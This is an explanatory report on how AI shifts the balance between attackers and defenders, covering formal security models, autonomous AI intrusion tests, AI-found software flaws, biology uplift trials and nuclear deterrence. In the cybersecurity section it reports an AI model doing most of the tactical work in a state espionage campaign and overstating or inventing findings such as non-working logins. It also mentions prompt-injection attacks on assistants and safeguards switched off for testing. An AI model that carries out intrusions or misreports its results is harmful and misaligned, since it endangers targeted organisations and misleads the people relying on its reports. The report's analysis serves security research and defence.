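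Attackers prize zero days, flaws that a program's makers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability *p*, and the defender independently finds and fixes each with probability *q*. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender does not fix is 100*p*(1 − *q*). This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model in different notation. In the last column of the table, the defender finds flaws at the same rate but fixes in time only 70 percent of those it finds.

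| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker holds | Chance the attacker holds at least one | Usable flaws if the defender fixes 70% of its finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 33 |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% | 33 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 30 |

Whether a new model appears to favor attackers or defenders can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each side searches independently, and we count the flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses. If a new model raises both sides' discovery rates from 10 to 50 percent, that count grows from 9 to 25. If existing models have already brought both sides to 50 percent and the new one raises them to 90, the count falls from 25 to 9. The result depends just as much on who has access. If both sides start at 50 percent and only the defender can use the new model at first,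 raising its rate to 90 percent, the attacker is left with 5 flaws. If only the attacker has the model, it is left with 45.

A defender's risk also depends on how many flaws the attacker needs. A thief who needs only one still succeeds about 63 percent of the time when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws. Both would have to find 99.9 percent before the thief's chance fell to about one in ten. Other operations need several flaws at once, as Stuxnet did. The American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz exploited four zero days in Windows. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, an attacker who needs any four has only about a 2 percent chance of holding them.

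Slow repair does the most to weaken the optimistic conclusion that better search tools eventually favor the defender. That conclusion holds when the defender fixes every flaw it finds. When it fixes only 70 percent, about 30 flaws stay open however good the search becomes, and the attacker finds nearly all of them.

The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, and each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw the attacker has found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that such overlap was rare, so finding and fixing flaws did little to deprive attackers of flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human researchers do, which would help defenders even in the early phase. Researchers could measure this overlap by running different systems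 on the same code and counting the flaws that more than one system finds.

### Skills and organizations

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the defender's rate, *q* in the formulas, depends heavily on the people and organizations that use the defender's tools, not only on the tools themselves. Complex software gives attackers an advantage because it contains too many flaws for anyone to find them all. But an organization can check for common errors before it installs a system, scan continually for new ones, and keep its software up to date. It also has complete access to its own machines, while an attacker has only certain ways in. Slayton judged that most failures of cyber defense up to then had resulted from poor management, and that attackers had succeeded because their goals were simpler.

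Slayton therefore compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defense to the defender, minus its cost. Stuxnet shows why both value and cost matter. The Iranian plant's computers could be hacked, but wrecking its centrifuges unnoticed took detailed knowledge of how the engineers ran them. Much of that knowledge was not stored on any computer, so the attackers needed human spies to get it. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders and set the Iranian program back by less than three months. The defense did well on cost alone, but the fate of the program mattered far more to both sides than what either spent, so a high cost would not necessarily deter another attack.

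Slayton concludes that one can assess the offense-defense balance only for a specific operation between specific adversaries, which complicates forecasts about AI. Skilled labor made up most of the cost for both attackers and defenders in Stuxnet, and AI can now replace some of that labor. The side with the greater shortage of skilled people stands to gain more, if it can make use of the AI.

Many defenders lack basic security practices. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes leading-edge organizations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff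 any security training in the past year.

Such neglect was often a reasonable risk because skilled attackers were scarce and had more vulnerable targets than they could handle, so a company of no special interest could expect them to pass it by. Murphy and Stone argue that AI changes this by making each additional attack cheaper. They also object to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to trailing-edge firms, because the result describes what happens when both sides invest more, and these firms tend to spend heavily only after an attack. A company that pays for better software from a large supplier also gets some of the supplier's defenses, but these don't cover the old systems it built itself.

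### Contests that keep moving

The 100-flaw example covers a single moment, but programmers keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws. Several formal models published in 2026 include how the contest between attackers and defenders changes over time, and their results depend strongly on their assumptions about that change.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems themselves, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an assistant reads. They prove that a defender will eventually block every attack on a finite list if each unblocked attack has at least some fixed chance of being found in every round of testing, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 100 possible attacks and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, 185 rounds are enough for 99 percent confidence that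 none remains. If the list keeps growing, the defender will still eventually block any particular attack, but may never have all of them blocked at once. Majumdar and Chavan also find that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely, so a measure that counts only break-ins would miss the benefit.

Whether AI appears to favor attackers can depend on whether one measures the share of flaws exploited or the number exploited in a given period. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) treats open flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's example, attackers exploit 2.06 flaws per unit of time. If AI makes new flaws appear, attacks succeed and patches arrive four times as fast, the typical length of the queue does not change, but successful exploits rise to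 8.24 per unit of time. A software engineer might judge the balance unchanged because attackers exploit the same share of new flaws as before, but an insurer would not, because they exploit four times as many per year. If patching alone does not speed up, successful exploits rise to 13.23 per unit of time.

Yun and colleagues also examined more than 4,000 real flaws in open-source software and found that very long patching delays were common enough to matter. The average repair time is therefore a poor measure of risk, because much of the risk comes from the few flaws that stay open for months or years.

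*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each open flaw as attracting a growing number of attackers. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than the defender discovers flaws and more slowly than it clears its backlog of patches. In the baseline, the growth rate is 0.15, against 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and a flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. Doubling the capabilities of both sides raises patching to 1.20, discovery to 0.50 and attacker growth to 0.55. Because attacker growth now exceeds discovery, a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers, which makes the expected number of exploits infinite.

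This result depends on which rates AI is assumed to increase. The calculation doubles the rate at which attackers arrive at a flaw, but not the rate at which they finish exploiting it and leave. If both doubled, the number of attackers would grow at a rate of 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw instead of 34. The example therefore shows that equal improvement does not guarantee equal safety, but it is not evidence that AI will make matters worse.

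*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds an attacker who adapts to the defenses in place. AI strengthens the attacker and also makes the defender's investments less effective. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack normally succeeds 20 percent of the time and new defenses cut that to about 8 percent. If the attacker's AI only doubles the force of the attack, the success rate rises to about 14 percent. If it also halves the benefit of the new defenses, the rate returns to 20 percent despite the money spent on them.

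For Bono, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on how much a warning from one system helps to protect the others. If it helps fully, a defender can add systems without falling behind, but if it doesn't help at all, each added system spreads the defender's effort thinner until it has almost no effect. This suggests that an assessor should look at how well companies share information about attacks as well as how good their tools are. But if attackers corrupt a supplier's software, the break-in spreads to its customers automatically, and shared warnings can only help to limit what the attackers do next.

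AI hardly speeds up some parts of an attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that a disk encrypts at the same speed whether a person or an AI gives the command, and that attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attacks down by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. The chance of a breach is sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides, so the simpler models, which apply one speed multiplier to everything, could mislead.

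### A checklist for society

All these models concern computers, but *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) is meant to cover any use of AI that harms or protects people. It treats the whole of society as the defender. It lists six factors, each with two parts, and applies them to disinformation.

| Factor | Its two parts | Example from disinformation |
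|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Breadth and depth of skill | Medical expertise can produce convincing false advice or catch subtle errors in it |
| Accessibility and control | Who can use the model, and in how many ways | Cheap access and detailed prompts let more people tailor propaganda |
| Adaptability | Ease of modifying the model, and of transferring its abilities to another | Users can train away a model's filters or adapt a detector to new tricks |
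| Spread and release | Control over distribution, and ease of building the model into other products | A developer can monitor a hosted service for misuse |
| Safeguards | Technical limits, and monitoring or audits | An unusual volume of requests may expose a campaign |
| Social and political setting | International stability and strength of regulation | Foreign governments may target a tense election; labeling rules may help voters |

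The list helps identify what a narrow test leaves out. Tight control of access, for instance, can limit the harm from a very capable model, though it also keeps the model from some defenders. But the list can't establish whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall, because most of the factors can help either side and Corsi and colleagues don't say how much each should count. Some factors also overlap. Publishing a model's weights affects access, adaptability and spread, so a simple score could count the same decision three times. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that measurable indicators still need to be developed.

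Treating society as a single defender also hides who gains and who loses. A model might help large newspapers detect forgeries while exposing small towns with no newspaper to more of them. A government could reasonably approve or oppose the model's release, depending on whom it most wants to protect.

### What a test before release can establish

Some developers already refer to the offense-defense balance in their release decisions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the cyber risk of a model called Beam as "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in that balance compared with similar open-weight models. The rating would be "Critical" if Beam made a decisive contribution to such a shift, and neither an openly released model nor a frontier model without strong safeguards could have made the same contribution.

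This definition usefully names a comparison case, but that case changes as the available models improve. Suppose that in the 100-flaw example a series of models raises both sides' discovery rates from 10 to 50 percent in steps of five points, and that open-weight models catch up after each step. Each release adds fewer than four flaws to the attacker's stock, so each might be judged immaterial, but together they raise the stock from 9 to 25. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would show the cumulative increase.

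The evidence behind such ratings often comes from capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the model must break into an isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls them only a proxy, since real targets have active defenders and real operations are less neatly defined. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses these puzzles to assess uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over other available tools, and uses 32 simulated environments to test whether models can carry out attacks on their own. A puzzle score alone measures the model's ability, not uplift, which requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the other tools. The same framework includes games between an attacking and a defending team, which come closer to measuring the offense-defense balance because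 they test both sides.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools. In an experiment described in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a model found none of nine planted bugs when working alone and all nine when using a purpose-built software framework. The perfect score would probably not carry over to other programs, since the framework went through five versions against this one target. The gap still matters for a release decision because a low score shows only the minimum a model can do, and outsiders with better tools may get more out of the same model after release.

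A better test would give the model equal budgets to attack and to repair the same software. Testers could record the share of flaws it finds, the share of its patches that work, how much separate searches overlap, and what each success costs. They could not measure in a laboratory how fast hospitals will install the patches, so the result would have to be conditional on that. In the 100-flaw example, a model that raises the share of flaws each side finds from 50 to 99 percent cuts the attacker's stock of unfixed flaws from 25 to 1 if defenders fix everything they find. If they fix 70 percent, the stock falls only from about 33 to 30.

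Evidence gathered after release is also hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI has contributed to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on their frequency is unknown, and a rise in recorded attacks could partly reflect better detection. The report also says that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails.

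The result also depends on decisions that testing the model cannot reveal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the idea of trailing-edge organizations to countries, whose defenders may lack a frontier model because of its price, limited infrastructure or another government's export rules. Releasing a model with early access for domestic defenders could make them safer but leave hospitals abroad more exposed if criminals get the model before those hospitals do.

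## What does the evidence from cybersecurity and biology show?

AI developers test extensively whether their models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so much of the evidence on AI's use in attacks comes from these two fields. It suggests that AI has several offense-defense balances. In cybersecurity, models can break into a well-built test network without human help and find flaws faster than people repair them, but they also help with the repairs. In biology, a randomized trial found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help in the laboratory, but defenders would need months to respond to a successful attack.

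### Breaking in

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

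That is a large saving in skilled labor, which made up most of the cost of Stuxnet for both sides. But the campaign is weak evidence about the offense-defense balance, because nobody knows what the same group would have achieved with its usual staff. Claude mainly added speed and scale, since the attackers relied on ordinary open-source tools that security testers also use. It also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

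Fourteen months later, two OpenAI models no longer needed a person to approve each step, at least in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, describes the test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted weak route in, and experts reviewed its design for security. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

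Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate on it were below 78 percent, a perfect record would occur less than one time in 20. How far the result carries over to other networks depends on the conditions of the test, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions.
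- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

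The missing security staff matter most for the offense-defense balance, because an attacker has little need to hide on a network that nobody monitors. In the security company Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for Sol, but the two models were almost level at evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent.

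Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organizations built different targets and the models AISI tested started with extra access. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do more with other tools or more time.

AISI says its findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Both tests measure what the model can do to a target, not how much safer the target would be if its owner had used the same model first.

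### Finding flaws and fixing them

The search for software flaws is a better place to compare the two sides, because attackers and defenders begin with the same task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used programs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the fairer price is the cost of all thousand runs, which would be the same for an attacker and a defender.

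The difficulty of turning a flaw into a working exploit used to give defenders some protection. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues then compared Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A judgment made in March that Anthropic's models favored defenders would have needed reconsidering in April.

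Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, although most of that count was the model's own estimate. Expert contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. Anthropic published fuller figures for open-source software in May. Its count of reports and repairs comes from a dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) quoted for other security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

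| Open-source flaws, as of late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws of all kinds, by the model's estimate | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to the projects concerned | 1,596 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 |

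The larger check had worse results than the one in April. About 91 percent of the flaws were real, but only 62 percent deserved a rating of high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws rated serious would deserve that rating, which is still a very large number to find in a few months.

The repair rate depends heavily on which flaws are counted. Projects had patched 6 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, but only 0.4 percent of the possible flaws the model flagged. Anthropic had people check serious findings before passing them on, to avoid swamping the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Most of the backlog in May was therefore waiting for human review and had not yet reached the maintainers.

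The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, concludes that Glasswing is overwhelming maintainers with findings of little value.

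Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but points out that the list covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own products, and any flaws they quietly repair do not appear on the list. VulnCheck's other figures suggest that 217 is too low. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, and projects usually publish an entry when a fix is ready. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442.

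Large organizations seem to be keeping up much better than small projects. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, and major suppliers now fix hundreds in a single update. These figures come from the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

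AI can also find mistakes in how an organization has set up its systems. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for such mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. This modest result can't fairly be compared with the 12 successful break-ins, because the two exercises used different systems and measures of success.

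### Getting fixes installed

A fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. In the meantime, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build a working attack from public clues such as these code changes, so projects gain less time than they used to by keeping a flaw secret while they prepare a repair. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his call for faster patches and releases.

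The effect of faster attacks depends on how quickly users install fixes. Suppose that on the day a fix is released, users start installing it at a steady rate and attackers start building an exploit. The table shows the share of users still exposed when the exploit is ready.

| Time until half of users have installed the fix | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 5 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
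| 32 days | 52% | 90% | 98% |
| 7 days | 5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 3% | 50% |

Faster attackers change little for users who are slow to install patches, because those users were already badly exposed. Users who take about a week lose the most, since a week was quick enough when an exploit took a month to write. An AI model that shortens exploit writing from 30 days to five raises the exposed share of this group from 5 to 61 percent. Automatic updates that reach half of all users within a day would lower that share to 3 percent, without any change in the AI available to either side.

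Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models audited PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers. The maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

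SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation five days after the release, though attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. This looks like a narrow success for the defenders, who found the flaws first and seem to have avoided the worst. But some had to take their own services partly offline, and a count of break-ins doesn't include that disruption. Careful intruders may also go unnoticed for longer than five days, and the attacks on the decoys show that working exploits existed while some real sites were probably still vulnerable.

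### Are there more attacks?

Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's NCSC still expected one, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. This asymmetry is plausible because a criminal loses little if their AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, while a hospital whose own agent crashes them has caused the harm it was trying to prevent.

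On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Three weeks earlier, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. The two statements are compatible because the attackers were not using the newly found flaws. The agency says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones to attack organizations that had neglected basic security. Murphy and Stone predicted much the same for trailing-edge firms.

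The NCSC's statement includes no figures. An exact count of AI-assisted attacks would still be hard to interpret, because it would rise as criminals switched to AI even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. A better measure would compare the total harm from all attacks with an estimate of what that harm would have been without AI.

### The forecasts of 2025

In 2025, two research institutes in Washington tried to predict how AI would affect the balance between cyber attackers and defenders. In a May report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expected AI to help both sides, gave no overall verdict, and listed actions by which defenders could improve their odds. *Tipping the Scales*, written by Caleb Withers and published that September by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS,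 2025), found that AI had so far benefited defenders because it let them quickly extend their responses to new threats, but that more autonomous models might shift the balance toward attackers.

CNAS was right that the pace of human work often limits cyber operations and that capable AI could remove this limit, but events moved faster than it expected. On September 23, about a week after Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign, CNAS described the ability of AI systems to carry out complex attacks on their own as "only nascent". AISI also had to revise its estimates of how fast AI cyber capability is growing. It tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long human experts take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months,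 or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded that rate as well.

It is still unclear whether the balance has shifted toward offense, as CNAS feared. Attack capabilities have grown as much as CNAS imagined, but the harm so far has not grown as much. Lohn's forecast fits this mixed record better, though partly because it ruled out so few outcomes.

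CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes a more specific claim that Lohn made in December 2025, after the espionage campaign. He argued that AI threatens defense in depth, the practice of protecting a network with several imperfect layers. If each of five layers stops 70 percent of attempts, about one attempt in 400 gets through all five. An attacker who tries ten times has a 2 percent chance of success, but one who makes a thousand attempts has a 91 percent chance. The Zero Energy result fits this argument, since the models could keep trying on a network with standard defenses. However, this calculation holds only if the defender never reacts. A security team that notices the tenth attempt and shuts the attacker out regains most of the protection.

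Carlini and colleagues think defenders will eventually have the advantage. They cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but they are now an essential part of how developers secure their code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view of its product. The comparison also leaves out how slowly fixes are installed, which held defenders back long before AI. Still, Carlini and colleagues concede that the transition may be "tumultuous" and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

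### The laboratory trial

Hardly any of this cyber evidence compares people who had AI with similar people who did not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment that made this comparison in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modeled a procedure used in virology. Some were randomly assigned access to AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

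The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 percent could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI roughly tripled the completion rate, from about 7 to 22 percent. If AI doubled the rate, the trial would miss the effect about 70 percent of the time.

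The results for single tasks do offer weak evidence of a small benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

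Models of the same period did much better on written tests. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent, while expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions from their own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Written tests leave out the problems that defeat most beginners in the laboratory, such as clumsy technique or contaminated samples, so a developer who relied on these tests alone would probably have overestimated how much models helped novices in 2025.

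The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026, because Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well over a year old. In cybersecurity, much less time separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run on Zero Energy, from GPT-6 Astra, which completed them all. Newer models may be better at spotting what went wrong in an experiment, and users have had more practice at asking them for help. But the improvement could be smaller than in cybersecurity, since no model can give a beginner manual skill. Only another trial could show how much more newer models help, and such trials are slow. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and published the result within three weeks. Hong and colleagues needed a summer of laboratory work and then about six months to publish, and by then developers had released better models.

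The result also covers only novices. A trained biologist or a government program does not have a beginner's problems with technique and might gain more from expert advice on one difficult step. Shaw and colleagues worried most about government programs.

### Why people are harder to protect than computers

Even a small uplift matters more in biology, because defenders have much less chance to recover. Moderna finished designing its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorized it on December 18, about 340 days after the genome appeared. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. If AI had cut the design work from two days to two minutes, the vaccine would have arrived only two days sooner. AI could save more time by helping to choose the best candidate or plan a trial, but volunteers would still have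 to receive the doses, and doctors would still have to wait to see who fell ill.

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but every dose of a vaccine must be manufactured, kept cold and injected into a person who may refuse it. The vaccine's protection also fades, and the virus may change. A hospital can restore lost data from a backup, but it can't bring back a patient who has died.

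Defenders also have to notice the attack, which may look like ordinary flu at first. If infections double every four days, health officials who detect an outbreak 12 days earlier have one-eighth as many cases to contain. AI could help by finding unusual patterns in hospital records or in genetic material from sewage, provided that someone collects the samples.

Some features of biology favor the defender. An attacker needs materials, equipment and weeks of manual work, and cannot repeat an experiment a thousand times overnight for $20,000. AI has helped attackers in cybersecurity mainly by making repeated attempts cheap, and much of that advantage is lost in laboratory work. A contagious disease may also spread to the attacker's own country, which should deter a government more than a group that wants to die with its victims. Clean indoor air and good masks work against many airborne germs,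 including unidentified ones, so a country can put these defenses in place before an attack.

### What AI adds to biological defense

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could defeat these checks. Working only on computers, they used AI to redesign known harmful proteins and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. They privately warned the programs' makers, and the updated programs flagged on average 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

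Anthropic did much the same for software when it reported flaws to open-source projects, but the repairs to the screening programs went more smoothly. Wittmann and colleagues had to persuade only a few specialist suppliers, whereas Anthropic's reports went to 281 projects. Biological defense can therefore be fast when it consists of software that a few suppliers maintain. But the updated programs don't protect against a customer who finds a company that does no screening, and nobody made the redesigned proteins to test whether they worked.

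AI can also help to design treatments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025), a team of AI agents designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments that might block the virus that causes Covid. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants. This is promising research, but it shortens the design stage, which was already quick for Moderna. A nanobody that works in a test tube still has to pass the same slow trials as any other drug.

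AI speeds up design for attackers and defenders, but in both fields the defender's slowest work comes after design. In cybersecurity, that work is installing fixes, which better management or automatic updates can cut from a month to a day. In biology, it is testing, manufacturing and vaccinating, which nobody knows how to do in a day. A government could reasonably decide that wide access to a model helps its cyber defenders on the whole and still want to restrict that model's help with virology.

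### Which findings measure the balance?

Most of these results measure capability, meaning what a model can do in a given setting. A few measure uplift, and only a few include both an attacker and a defender.

| Evidence | What it measures | What a measure of the balance would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Capability, in real attacks | The group's likely success without AI |
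| Mythos Preview's findings | Capability to find and exploit flaws | Whether users install fixes before attackers strike |
| Zero Energy | Capability to break into one network | Defenders who respond, with AI of their own |
| AISI's check of its own platform | Capability to find mistakes for a defender | Whether an attacker would have found them first |
| PHP emergency | The balance, in a single case | Counts of patched and compromised sites |
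| NCSC's reports on attacks | Part of the balance, without figures | Total harm, and an estimate of harm without AI |
| Trial with 153 novices | Uplift for novices | Any defender at all |
| DNA screening study | The balance at one checkpoint | Proof that the proteins work, and the share of orders that companies screen |

In cybersecurity, AISI could fill part of the gap by adapting Lynn-Jones's desert exercise to Zero Energy. One copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would get a fixed budget to repair the network, and a second copy would attack it with a growing budget until it succeeded half the time. The ratio of the two budgets would be a small-scale version of Glaser and Kaufmann's measure, at least for a network whose owner installs every repair immediately. In biology, no responsible laboratory could run the same contest with a dangerous virus and real people, so any estimate of the balance has to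 combine trials of what attackers can do with separate evidence on how quickly health services detect and respond to an outbreak.

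## Does stronger defense always make nuclear rivals safer?

A better defense can make war between nuclear powers more likely, although offense-defense theory usually counts a defender's advantage as good for peace. Each side holds back because the other could still destroy its cities after suffering a first strike. Strategists call this ability to retaliate second-strike capability. A shield that takes it away from a rival makes attacking that rival safer. A hospital that patches its software poses no such threat to others.

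### A shield and 100 warheads

Suppose state A has 100 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, and state B could destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack. The other ten would hit ten of B's cities, which is normally enough to deter B. Then B builds a shield that can stop eight warheads.

| A's warheads that land on B | No shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| If A attacks first | 100 | 92 |
| If B attacks first and A retaliates | 10 | 2 |

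The shield harms nobody by itself. It protects poorly against a full attack, since 92 warheads would still land, and works well only if B has struck first.

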